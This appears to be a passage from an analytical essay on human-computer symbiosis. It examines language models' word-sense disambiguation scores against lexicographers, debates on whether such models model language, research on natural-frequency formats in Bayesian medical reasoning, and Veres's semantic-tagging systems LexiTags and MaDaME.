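GPT-5.5's score rose by ten points when the same answers were marked against a different key. In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in two of "10 auctioned fields", the 2022 key defined "fields" as land cleared of trees. All three lexicographers and all three leading models chose the meaning that covers oil fields.

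The new answer key could favour GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers could only change answers that GPT-5.5 had disputed. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after GPT-5.5 had flagged those answers, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, so the new key does not simply reward agreement with GPT-5.5. It may still favour habits that language models share.

The fairest comparison with the human expert uses the 2022 key and avoids lexEN. On that key, the expert scored 91.25 and the three leading models scored about 92. The models' score leaves out the 56 dropped items, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 91 even if it had got all of them wrong. One expert and 400 items can't give a precise measure of human ability, but the nine-point human advantage of 2025 has disappeared.

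Some of the items also resemble Veres's last example of a trip to the bank, where the deciding information lies outside the sentence. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the word "study" could by itself mean the research or the document that describes it. The next sentence mentions what "the report" would disclose, which shows that "study" means the document. All three lexicographers and all three models chose that meaning.

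### The cases that remain

The 95 per cent is an average over many easy items. The three models got only 65 to 68 per cent right on the 307 items that the lexicographers reviewed and kept.

Experts find these cases difficult too. The three lexicographers chose the same meaning for only 35.5 per cent of the 363 flagged items. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.537, which is moderate. These figures cover only items where strong models had disputed the answer key, so experts presumably agree much more often on ordinary text.

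Much of the trouble comes from WordNet, which separates meanings that readers rarely need to tell apart. It gives "however" one meaning for a concession and another for a contrast. It also separates "evidence" as grounds for a belief from "evidence" in a trial. In one test sentence, a court finds no evidence that passion drove a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday meaning and the third chose the legal one, and both choices are reasonable.

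When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, the lexicographers' three-way agreement rose to 63.1 per cent, and the models' accuracy on the 307 hard items rose to about 87 per cent. Some of this gain was automatic, because merging cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. To measure how much, they also merged meanings at random to the same extent. Random merging added 9 or 10 points to the models' scores, while merging related meanings added 19 to 22. The groups of related meanings were Glite's own, and three public groupings of WordNet's meanings gave lower scores on the hard items, between 78 and 81 per cent.

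People remain slightly better than models at the finest distinctions between meanings, though few users of a search engine or a translation program would notice. On the hard items, with WordNet's full list of meanings, the average kappa was 0.600 between two lexicographers and about 0.55 between a lexicographer and a model, a statistically significant difference. With merged meanings, the figures were indistinguishable, at 0.805 and 0.812.

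The three models agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.932 on merged meanings) much more closely than with any person. They also shared mistakes. In the phrase "negotiation text", all three labeled "negotiation" as a discussion, while all three lexicographers labeled it as the activity of negotiating. If models tend to make the same errors, there is a reason to involve people even when they are no more accurate, because a person is a better check on a model than another model is.

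Navigli also points out that language models often misclassify the rarer meanings of a word, and that translation systems are still biased towards the common ones. In one test, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one and asked models to choose from the original word's meanings. GPT-4 got about 56 per cent right, compared with about 70 per cent on a multiple-choice test with real words. With real words, it seems to have relied partly on what it had learned about each word, not only on the sentence.

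GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models can't be choosing meanings mainly by how common they are, because always choosing the most common one scores only 61.6 per cent on lexEN. WordNet lists common meanings first, but the models don't rely much on that order either. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the lists, always choosing the top meaning scored 25.2 per cent, but five leading models lost only 0.23 points on average.

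A list of meanings makes the task easier in one way, since the model doesn't have to supply WordNet's meanings itself, but it may also make the task harder. Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, notes that models in the study by Meconi and colleagues did better when they could explain a word freely, reaching up to 98 per cent. Someone explaining "evidence" in the jury sentence, for example, doesn't have to decide whether the meaning is legal or everyday.

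Most historical languages, and many living ones, have no complete list of this kind. Ciletti built a program for them in which a language model translates the sentence and suggests English definitions of the word, and a search program then finds similar meanings in an English WordNet. The best version's 50 suggestions included the right meaning for 96 per cent of 150 occurrences of Latin and Ancient Greek verbs such as "see" and "hear", but a person or another program must still choose from the 50.

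### Models of language or models of a corpus

Veres had earlier argued from the failures of statistical systems, but in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2022) accepted that they performed language tasks very well and argued that this success is irrelevant to theories of language.

He argues that a neural network's success with a language can't show that the language has no grammar. If networks explained English because they handle it so well without explicit rules, linguists could do without grammars. But the same kind of network also writes computer programs, so by the same reasoning it would explain programming languages, and we could do without grammars for those too. That is absurd, because the designers of a programming language write a grammar that determines which programs are valid. John Backus of IBM, inspired by Chomsky's work, invented the notation they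 use.

Veres's evidence came from models that wrote programs with few syntax errors, but whose programs often didn't work. In one study, GPT-Neo made syntax errors in only about 3 per cent of its solutions to introductory exercises, yet the best model in the study passed under 15 per cent of the tests of whether such programs worked. Models have since become much better at writing programs that work. This doesn't weaken the argument, which Veres considered more permanent than earlier criticisms of neural networks because it assumes that the networks succeed.

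*A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language* (Veres, 2022) considers two possibilities. One is that the network has learned the grammar, which would make it a new way of carrying out rules but add little to our understanding of them. The other is that it extrapolates from statistical properties of its training data, and so can imitate what a rule produces without knowing the rule. Veres favours the second and calls such networks "universal mimics".

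The first possibility is more interesting than he allows, because a network might learn rules that no linguist has thought of. If researchers could extract those rules, they would have a new theory of grammar to test, even though the network was only carrying out rules.

Veres also proposed replacing the term "language model" with "corpus model" (a corpus is a collection of text). What a network learns depends heavily on which texts its developers choose, and developers often filter web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. Researchers who agree with Norvig that the proper evidence is language as people actually use it have no obvious reason to discard badly written pages. Veres suspects that those who do are "smuggling grammaticality in by the back door".

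The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod disagrees with the new name. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Modelling Language* that after training a model to predict a corpus, developers train it further on other material, including people's ratings of its answers. They also judge it by tests of comprehension, usually on text kept out of the training data, and use techniques to reduce memorisation. A model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would probably do badly on those tests.

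For example, BERT's original training included guessing whether one sentence followed another. Researchers found that this task lowered the model's scores on comprehension tests, so they dropped it from a successor, RoBERTa. They were trying to improve those scores rather than copy the corpus.

This is a good reply to the claim that a language model merely summarises its training text, but it doesn't remove the suspicion about grammaticality and may even strengthen it. One of the tests Grindrod mentions involves judging whether sentences are acceptable, the same kind of judgement that Chomsky wanted linguists to use and Norvig rejected.

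Grindrod also thinks that we can learn about language from language models, but not about the speaker's mind. A language such as English is partly a set of conventions that a community shares. These conventions show up in what large numbers of people write, so a network trained on that writing can serve as a model of the language, much as predator-prey equations can model the fish of the Adriatic. Linguists can study the network, but they must still produce the theory themselves.

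The two authors have fairly similar views of the mind. Grindrod accepts that there is a strong case against treating language models as theories of how people process language. GPT-3, for instance, learned from about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any child encounters.

### An explanation is not a forecast

In premise 1, "human-like understanding" can mean understanding that works the way a person's does, or understanding that lets a machine do what a person can do. Premise 1 may well be true in the first sense. High scores on tests of word meaning don't show that a model arrives at meanings as people do, and the arguments about grammar concern this difference. In the second sense, the 2026 results have largely refuted it for the example Veres chose.

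Premise 2 depends on the second meaning. Two systems can reach the same result by different steps, as the shopper and the till do, so we can't conclude that a machine's answers will be worse just because its steps are unlike a person's.

Veres's later work makes the same point. If a network can succeed at language without explaining anything about the mind, then we can't use a theory of the mind to conclude that the network will fail. He can keep premise 1 as a claim about explanation, but he can't derive premise 2 from it.

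A difference in mechanism could still matter to a designer, because people may find it hard to read and correct the intermediate work of a machine that doesn't represent a problem as they do. That would hinder strong symbiosis even if the machine's answers were excellent.

### Beyond word meanings

Premise 2 is only that machines will stay weak at some things, so it can still be true if one example no longer holds. But a designer needs to know which things those are. In 2017 Veres wrote that AI matched people only in very narrow domains and that barriers prevented similar success elsewhere, but his main examples of a barrier came from language.

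His 2022 paper also describes a possible weakness in programming. In a test of Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on published computer code, researchers chained together simple instructions, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing the vowels. Codex's performance fell exponentially as the chain grew. Veres thought human programmers were unlikely to show this pattern, since they would only have to link simple steps together.

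On that evidence, a designer might have had a person plan the steps of a program and a model write each one. The case for this has weakened as models have become better at programming, and the human advantage on word meanings shrank from nine points to almost nothing in about a year. Anyone who gives a step to a person because machines do it badly should retest that step whenever a better model appears.

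## Fitting information to human reasoning

Veres's third premise is that people have known weaknesses that machines can compensate for. Human reasoning changes much more slowly than software, so a design that compensates for a human weakness should stay useful longer than one that compensates for a machine's. For Veres, the designer needs to know that people do badly at a task and also needs a hypothesis about how they will reason. If that hypothesis is wrong, the interface may not help, even if its numbers are accurate.

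His main illustration is a question about breast cancer screening that psychologists have studied since the early 1980s.

### One problem in two forms

The probability that a woman of forty who attends routine screening has breast cancer is 1 per cent. If she has it, the probability that her mammogram will be positive is 80 per cent. If she does not, the probability of a positive result is still 9.6 per cent. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is it that she has breast cancer?

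David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 American physicians put the answer between 70 and 80 per cent, when it is about 7.8 per cent. An article for the Association for Psychological Science describes Eddy's survey as informal and notes that physicians' estimates varied widely in later, more systematic tests, so his survey doesn't reliably show how common the mistake is.

The usual explanation is that the physicians neglected the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Only 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the other 99 produces most of the positive results.

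Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Reading the vertical bar as "given", it is:

P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / [P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) + P(positive | no cancer) × P(no cancer)]

With the numbers from the problem, this becomes:

0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

Veres's text gives the false-positive rate as 9.69 per cent, but the calculation uses 9.6. He may have copied the inconsistency, since a reprint of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 paper also gives both figures. The discrepancy hardly affects the answer, which would be 7.7 per cent using 9.69.

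In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 / (8 + 95), or 8 out of 103, which is again about 7.8 per cent.

| Step | With probabilities | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the share without cancer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | Not needed |
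| Cancer and a positive result | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 8, already given |
| No cancer and a positive result | 0.096 × 0.99 = 0.095 | 95, already given |
| All positive results | 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103 | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Share of positives with cancer | 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078 | 8 / 103 = 0.078 |

With counts, the reader avoids a subtraction and two multiplications and only has to add and divide whole numbers. The reader can also ignore the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. Somebody still has to work out that 9.6 per cent of 990 is about 95, but a computer can do that before the person starts, and in this sense it compensates for a human weakness.

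The counts must all come from one population, and the term "natural frequencies" covers only counts of this kind. If the problem said that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 without it, the reader would still have to combine these counts with the base rate, just as with percentages. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) describes an experiment by Lewis and Keren in which 30 per cent of participants answered correctly when the counts came from one population, but only 4 per cent did with the other kind.

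### Why the form might matter

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all", and many psychologists came to believe that the mind has no algorithm for Bayesian inference. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the experiments couldn't show this, because nearly all of them had used probabilities or percentages. Similarly, a system that fails to multiply Roman numerals may still have a multiplication algorithm that works only on Arabic numerals.

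They agreed that the two versions of the mammography problem contain the same information and have the same answer, but argued that equivalent representations can require different algorithms, and that people might have one but not the other.

They expected people to have the algorithm for counts because, before there were statistics, people learned about risks from the cases they had seen. They imagined an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. She remembers that 8 of the 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the others. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century.

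To test the idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. They wrote four versions of each problem, two using probabilities and two using counts. In each pair, one version gave the usual three pieces of information, and a shorter one gave only two: how many people test positive, and how many both test positive and have the disease. Every student solved each problem in two versions, a week apart, and wrote down their working. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the method were right, which excluded lucky guesses.

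| Percentage of correct answers | Three pieces of information | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16 | 28 |
| Counts | 46 | 50 |

The shorter version helped much more with probabilities than with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted this, because shortening the problem removes several steps from the calculation with probabilities but at most one addition from the calculation with counts.

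Yet the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The shorter versions of the mammography problem each take a single division, either 0.8 per cent by 10.3 per cent or 8 by 103. But across the 15 problems, the success rates for the shorter versions were 28 per cent with percentages and 50 per cent with counts. Whole numbers may be easier to work with, or it may be easier to see what they refer to. The question also differed, since students who received counts filled in "___ out of ___" and the others gave a percentage.

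In a smaller study, 15 students in Konstanz did no better when problems said "1% of women" instead of "the probability is 1%", a change that a designer might think was enough. They gave 60 correct solutions with the percentage wording and 66 with the probability wording.

### Why most people still fail

Later experiments confirmed that counts help, but found much lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 results from 30 papers. In the version they published in 2017, an average of 4 per cent of people solved the problems when given probabilities, compared with 24 per cent when given natural frequencies.

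In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem with probabilities and another with counts, and asked them to write out their calculations. In 49 per cent of cases, students who received counts turned them into probabilities. Only 18 per cent turned probabilities into counts.

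Students did much better on a problem about heroin addiction when they reasoned with counts rather than probabilities. Those who received counts and used them were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who converted them into probabilities. Among students who received probabilities, 53 per cent of those who converted them into counts were right, compared with 13 per cent of those who did not.

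Weber and colleagues attribute this to habit, because German schools teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, and people often stick to a method they know even when an easier one is available. This explanation is plausible, but the students chose their own methods, and those who chose counts may have been better at this kind of problem anyway. The experiment also made switching easier than usual, because the questions allowed either kind of answer.

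The result means that a designer following Veres's proposal can supply the right information and still be wrong about the algorithm people use. The counts suit a person who adds 8 and 95, but many of these students followed a different procedure.

People who receive probabilities also use several procedures. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews a study by Woike and colleagues of more than 10,000 answers to Bayesian reasoning problems. Bayes' theorem and five faulty shortcuts accounted for about 64 per cent of the answers to problems with probabilities. One shortcut is to give the base rate alone. Another is to subtract the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate, which is 80 per cent in the mammography problem. The result there is 70.4 per cent, within the range that Eddy's physicians favoured.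 A program that received this answer could reasonably guess the mistake and respond to it, whereas a printed page presents the same information to everyone.

Wording also matters. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using medical screening problems. A standard version of one problem, about a test for Down syndrome in pregnancy, says that "12 of every 15 such women" will have a positive result. The improved version spells out who the 12 and the 15 are, and introduces the 799 false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue to add the two numbers. Counts led to better answers than probabilities only when the problems had the improved wording.

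Sirota and colleagues also cite work by Pighin and colleagues, who found that natural frequencies may help the general public very little with medical problems. Another group has since published evidence against this, but *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (2024) supports Pighin's finding. Its three studies all used natural frequencies, and only 14 to 17 per cent of answers were correct. The average of 24 per cent may therefore be too optimistic for a leaflet or website that anyone might read.

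Numeracy, or skill with numbers, may explain part of the variation. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015) reports that Chapman and Liu found a benefit from counts only among highly numerate people. In earlier research on other kinds of judgement, less numerate people had gained the most from an easier format. These findings may be compatible, because if a problem is so hard that less numerate people fail it in either format, only more numerate people can benefit from counts.

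Pictures can make these problems easier. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which children saw the counts as rows of small symbols. Most of the fourth-graders found the exact answer, as did most of the children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with arithmetic. So even people with poor arithmetic can sometimes solve these problems if the display suits them.

Familiarity with a method also matters. In another study from the review, Kim and colleagues taught South Korean medical students either a formula or a tree of counts, and about 86 per cent of answers were correct after either kind of training. Students with no previous instruction gained more from the tree, but those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with the formula. A hypothesis about how people in general reason may therefore be too broad for a designer, who needs to know how the intended users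 reason and what they have already learned.

### Two explanations for the same display

Psychologists still disagree about why counts help. One group, which includes Brase and Hill, thinks the mind is tuned to frequencies because people and their ancestors learned about the world one case at a time. The other group thinks counts help by making nested sets visible: the 8 women are part of the 10, who are part of the 1,000. If the second group is right, anything that shows these relations equally clearly should help just as much, even without counts.

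Girotto and Gonzalez tried to separate the two explanations by describing a single person's "chances" in whole numbers, such as 3 chances out of 10. People did well, apparently without frequencies. Brase and Hill object that "10 chances" sounds a lot like ten tests. When Brase asked participants how they had understood the phrase, those who had taken it to mean frequencies did better than those who had thought of probabilities. But this doesn't settle the matter, because people who are good at these problems may be more likely to think of frequencies.

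Experiments with pictures give mixed evidence for the idea that the mind is tuned to frequencies. Brase found that grids of small symbols helped much more than overlapping circles, which favours the idea. Fenwick and colleagues cite an experiment by Sirota and others in which more realistic symbols brought no benefit, and diagrams helped only when they clarified relations between sets that the text had obscured. McDowell and Jacobs found that adding a visual aid raised success from 4 to 26 per cent with probabilities, and from 24 to 47 per cent with counts. A picture with probabilities did about as well as counts alone, which is hard to explain if only frequencies help.

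The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have pointed out that their 1995 account already included both the relations between sets and the simpler arithmetic. Johnson and Tubau (2015) write that researchers widely agree that counts help in both ways.

Both sides would recommend the same numbers for the mammography problem, 8 and 95, so a designer doesn't need to know which side is right. For a new problem, the choice could matter. A designer who thinks the mind is tuned to frequencies would draw individual people, while one who favors the nested-sets explanation might be content with a diagram of percentages.

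The safest approach is to work out what the reader has to do to answer a particular question. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that counts helped only when the problem took a single mental step and the question asked for a count. When participants had to apply the result to a group of a different size, they did better if the question asked for a probability. This makes sense because someone who knows that 8 of 103 women have cancer must rescale both numbers to make a prediction about 350 women, whereas 7.8 per cent applies to a group of any size.

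Changing the question can reverse the advantage of counts over probabilities. In *How general is the natural frequency effect*, Stegmüller and colleagues asked for the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. According to Fenwick and colleagues, probabilities led to better answers than counts in three of the five ways of presenting the information.

These results support Veres's advice to think about the algorithm before choosing the format. But two rival hypotheses predicted that the counts would help, so we can't tell from their success which is true. A designer can correctly predict the steps a reader will take and still be wrong about why the mind finds them easy.

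### From a display to a partnership

As with Day's medication matrix, a better display does not by itself make the computer depend on the person, since the computer could finish the calculation and print "7.8 per cent". It would depend on the doctor if the doctor had information the computer lacked, such as a family history that puts this patient's risk at 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The doctor would then supply the right comparison group, and the computer would do the calculation. If the test is equally accurate for women like her, then of 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, as do about 91 of the 950 without cancer. The patient's probability of having cancer is therefore 40 out of 131, or about 31 per cent.

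The easiest display to read is a poor choice for this work. If the screen shows only that 8 of 103 women with positive results have cancer, the doctor can't see the base rate and so can't correct it. Ayal and Beyth-Marom similarly note that people who solve the problem directly from the counts don't necessarily learn what the base rate does. A tree that starts with 1,000 women, divides them into 10 with cancer and 990 without, and then shows the 8 and the 95 who test positive takes a little longer to read, but the doctor can change the 10 to 50 and see how the result changes.

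There is some evidence that people reason better when they can change a display. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (2015), Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues gave people a pack of cards representing the information in a problem. People who could handle and rearrange the cards reasoned better, both with natural frequencies and with probabilities for a single case. The benefit also appeared with other types of card, and with problems whose numbers did not match the cards perfectly.

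The researchers tested several explanations for why handling the cards helped. The two theories emphasise visible sets and countable objects, but making all the sets explicit in the pack was not enough to account for the improvement, and neither was the countable layout that people produced by moving the cards. People's level of engagement with the task did not explain it either.

The cards do no calculating, so this is not yet a symbiosis. A program could recalculate the counts each time the doctor moved a group of patients. This might help more than the cards do, or it might take away the work that made the cards useful. A designer could find out by testing the same people's reasoning with and without the automatic recalculation.

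## Two systems built on the principle, and what the design requires

In 2017 Veres offered two programs he had helped build as examples of strong symbiosis. LexiTags stores bookmarks, and MaDaME adds labels to web pages so that search engines can interpret them. In both, a person chooses the meaning of a word from a list, and the program uses that meaning for tasks it could not do with the word alone.

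LexiTags resembles Delicious, a site where people saved web addresses with their own keywords, called tags. Such tags take little effort to add but make searching unreliable. *LexiTags* (Veres, 2011) describes a Delicious user who put the tag ANT on pages about Actor Network Theory, an approach in sociology, while most other people who used the tag meant Apache Ant, a tool for programmers. A search for ANT returned pages on both topics.

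### From "cat" to a category

LexiTags avoids this by attaching each tag to an entry in WordNet, which researchers at Princeton University began in 1985. Each entry is a synset, a set of words that share a meaning. "Cat" belongs to several synsets, including {cat, true cat} for the animal, {guy, cat, hombre, bozo} for a man and {cat-o'-nine-tails, cat} for the whip. WordNet also links related synsets. For example, it links "conference" to its hypernym, or broader term, "meeting". The version that Rothe and Schütze used in *AutoExtend* (2015) has 147,478 words and 117,791 synsets. LexiTags adds DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, for names and new technologies that WordNet lacks.

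In Veres's walk-through of an iPhone prototype, the user photographs a cat and types the tags "cat" and "cute", which the program marks as undefined. When the user taps "cat", the program shows five of the word's ten senses, and the user picks the animal sense or scrolls down for the rest.

Choosing a sense takes less work when the right one is near the top of the list. The 2011 program compares each possible sense with the tags the user has already defined, so if one of them is "pet", the animal sense of "cat" should move above the whip sense. There are no earlier tags to compare with the first one, so the program lists its most common senses first. Veres considered analysing the whole web page instead, but thought this might take too long.

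Veres described a later version in *Crowdsourced Semantics with Semantic Tagging*, in the workshop proceedings edited by Acosta, Aroyo and colleagues (2013). That version ordered all senses by frequency, and he was still investigating how to use the other tags. In his experience, the intended sense was among the first two or three.

LexiTags stores the result in RDF, a standard format for recording facts as links between items. The record contains the word the user typed, the synset it stands for, the user's identity and the date. Because the word and its meaning are stored separately, "cat" and "cats" can share a synset while the record keeps the form the user typed. LexiTags discards any tag the user leaves undefined.

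The program can then look for general categories. It starts from each tag and follows the hypernym links upwards, so "conference" leads to "meeting", then "gathering", and eventually "entity", the top of WordNet's hierarchy of nouns. Paths from different tags meet along the way, and each broader term is a possible category. In the 2011 description, the program keeps a term only if:

- it has at least two children, meaning that at least two branches of the user's own tags meet there
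- it is more than six steps from the top, which excludes terms so broad that they cover almost everything.

The user can change both thresholds. Veres tried different settings on about 100 bookmarks and 400 tags from one user. With a minimum of two children and a low limit on distance from the top, every tag except "weather" got a category, but the categories were so general that "fund" and "date" both came under "measure". When he required five children, "measure" disappeared because it had only those two tags, and the more specific "organization" replaced "group". More tags had no category, but Veres found the remaining categories much more useful for browsing.

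### What a chosen sense adds to "suit"

The chosen senses can also improve recommendations based on word embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a word. The Skip-gram model, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) extends, adjusts the vectors until each is good at predicting the words that appear near its own word. "Tuxedo" and "trousers" occur in similar company, so they get similar vectors. A common measure of the similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

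cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A bookmarking service could use it to recommend pages whose tags are close to one of the user's own.

These embeddings give each spelling a single vector, even if it has several meanings. "Suit" can mean a set of clothes, a lawsuit, or to be suitable. Veres found that word2vec, a widely used program for making embeddings, mixed words about clothes with words about suiting someone's needs. In the word2vec vectors that Rothe and Schütze used, which were trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, the ordinary words nearest to "suit" were "lawsuit", "countersuit", "complaint" and "counterclaim". Someone who tagged a tailor's page "suit" could therefore get recommendations about litigation.

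AutoExtend, Rothe and Schütze's system, separates the meanings. It treats a word's vector as the sum of one part for each sense, and a synset's vector as the sum of the parts that its words contribute:

suit = suit (clothes) + suit (lawsuit) + suit (be acceptable) + …

{lawsuit, suit, case} = lawsuit (lawsuit) + suit (lawsuit) + case (lawsuit)

Nobody knows in advance how to divide "suit" into these parts, so AutoExtend builds the synset vectors from the word vectors, rebuilds the word vectors from the synset vectors, and adjusts the division until the rebuilt vectors match the originals as closely as possible. "Suit" shares its legal sense with "lawsuit" and "case", so their vectors help determine which part of the "suit" vector represents that sense. The system also favours similar vectors for synsets that WordNet links, which helps when a synset contains only one word.

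The words nearest to the clothes sense were "zoot-suit", "tuxedo", "gabardine", "tux" and "pinstripe", which would be far more useful to the person with the tailor's page. AutoExtend can compute these vectors without the user, but it can't tell from the tag alone which one the user needs. In LexiTags, the user makes that choice. Veres said semantic tags make such recommendations possible, but did not measure how good they were.

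### MaDaME and the nearest category

MaDaME (Meta Data Made Easy) is for web developers. In 2011 Google, Bing and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared set of types, such as Movie and Product, that developers can add to the code of their pages. Search engines can then show extra details about those pages in their results.

Schema.org's types reflect what people search for, so some are odd. Veres (2019), in *Making Sense of schema.org with WordNet*, points out that schema.org classifies a beach as a civic structure with opening hours, has no type for a cave, and offers only MenuSection for a chicken. With MaDaME, developers don't have to learn these classifications.

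*Schema.org for the Semantic Web with MaDaME*, a paper by Veres and Eivind Elseth in a volume edited by Lohmann (2013), explains how the program works. The developer loads a page, highlights a word and picks its WordNet sense. If the program's mapping file pairs that sense with a schema.org type, the program adds the type to the page. Otherwise it collects the broader senses above the chosen one, and all the narrower senses beneath those. It searches each branch of this tree to the bottom before trying the next, and stops when it reaches a sense that has a type.

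"Ridge", for example, has no type of its own, but the broader "geological formation" corresponds to Landform, so MaDaME labels the ridge a Landform. It also adds the WordNet sense and a more specific type, UplandArea, from another classification, SUMO.

The nearest type is often too general to be much use. Veres and Elseth ran the search on 4,350 random nouns and found that the types were on average only 0.689 levels below the top of schema.org's hierarchy. The search therefore labelled most nouns Thing, which covers everything, or one of its immediate subtypes. They called this somewhat disappointing, but suggested that schema.org itself might be the cause. The search can also pick a poor type when a better one exists. Veres's 2013 paper on LexiTags describes a film trailer that MaDaME labelled Intangible, although VideoObject would probably have been better.

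### Six requirements

Veres's programs and the arguments of his 2017 paper suggest six requirements for a strongly symbiotic design, though he did not list them himself. LexiTags clearly meets only two of them.

1. The designer needs a hypothesis about how people do the task. LexiTags partly meets this requirement. Veres assumed that users already have a meaning in mind when they type a tag and only need to recognise it. This is plausible, but his evidence about how quickly people resolve ambiguity came from listening to sentences, which is different from matching a meaning to a dictionary entry. He was also still experimenting with the display. One synset for "cat" contains no other word, so showing it would not help anyone to identify the sense.

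2. The person and the machine need known weaknesses that each can cover for the other. LexiTags met this requirement when Veres built it, because programs often chose the wrong sense and people are bad at remembering where they put things. People still forget, but programs have become much better at choosing senses.

3. The person and the machine need a shared representation. LexiTags meets this requirement with the synset. The user can read its words and definition, the program can follow its links, and if the user picks a different synset the program can work from that instead.

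4. What the person contributes has to change what the machine computes next. LexiTags meets this requirement too, since each chosen sense affects the categories and, in the 2011 version, the order of senses for the next tag.

5. The exchange has to be quick enough to be worth the effort. Veres wanted tagging with senses to be no harder than ordinary tagging, but had not tested whether it was. The user with 400 tags had to make about 400 extra choices.

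6. The user needs something in return. LexiTags partly meets this requirement, by offering categories to browse and searches that don't confuse one meaning with another. But in 2013 Veres still had programming to do before all the parts worked together.

The last two requirements are closely related, because people will do more work if they get more in return. Zigtag, a rival service, let users save tags and define them later, and users left a large proportion undefined. LexiTags forces users to do the extra work by discarding undefined tags, but this could just as easily drive them to a service that doesn't require it. MaDaME's trade-off looks better, because developers who define a few words on each page avoid studying schema.org and may attract more visitors.

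### Evidence from users

Veres did not test his claim of joint accuracy by comparing LexiTags with people using ordinary tags, or with a program that chose the senses automatically. The 2013 results came from one user's bookmarks and were meant to show which categories emerged.

The evidence for MaDaME is similarly limited. Veres and Elseth chose key words on five web pages that already had schema.org labels, and the program's types matched the existing ones every time. The result is encouraging for the mapping, but Veres and Elseth did not report a trial with ordinary developers, who might choose different words or senses.

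In *Semantic Tagging on Historical Maps*, Haslhofer, Robitza and colleagues (2013) tested a similar step in another program. They asked 24 people, mainly information science students, to write notes on old maps and tag them in four ways: typing plain tags, choosing from tags that people had entered earlier, choosing from Wikipedia topics that the program suggested, or choosing from such topics shown with a short summary of each article.

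Participants accepted an average of 2.71 plain tags per note, compared with 2.37 Wikipedia topics without summaries and 3.04 with them. These differences were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in how demanding participants rated each method. Haslhofer and colleagues concluded from the ratings that the extra step did not increase the load on users.

That conclusion is too strong, because 24 people are too few to rule out a difference. The analysis also treated each participant's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which usually makes a difference harder to detect. When participants ranked the methods directly, 20 of the 24 said that plain tags took the least mental effort. But 17 ranked Wikipedia topics with summaries as the most useful, and 22 ranked plain tags as the least useful. So they noticed the extra effort and mostly thought it worthwhile,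 at least during a paid session of about 45 minutes.

The experiment also shows how involving a person can make a program faster. Careful disambiguation would have delayed the suggestions, so the researchers set it to the lowest level. They could tolerate more bad suggestions because the user made the final choice.

Participants never had to find their saved pages again, although that is the main reason for bookmarking. To test LexiTags properly, researchers could have three groups save the same pages, one using plain tags, one using word senses that a program chose, and one using word senses they chose themselves. A month later, the researchers could measure how quickly each group found the pages it needed.

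### Skill and purpose

A LexiTags user has the skill to disambiguate a tag and also knows what they meant by it and what they want it for. Language models now largely have that skill. A model that can read the page should easily identify the right sense of "suit" on a tailor's website or "ANT" in an article about sociology. Veres accepted in 2019 that nobody would need to choose senses for MaDaME by hand if automatic methods became accurate enough.

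However, the page may contain no clue to the user's purpose. Someone who saves a tailor's website might be preparing for an interview, planning a wedding or finding costumes for a play, and would want a different tag in each case. A system could not tell which from the page alone, however well it understood language, and neither could another person.

Haslhofer and colleagues likewise believe that only the person who creates a tag knows exactly what it means. They classified 52 per cent of the 221 tags in their experiment as personal, meaning people added them for their own use. This share is probably higher than usual, because the researchers asked participants to annotate places they knew, and many chose places where they had lived or studied.

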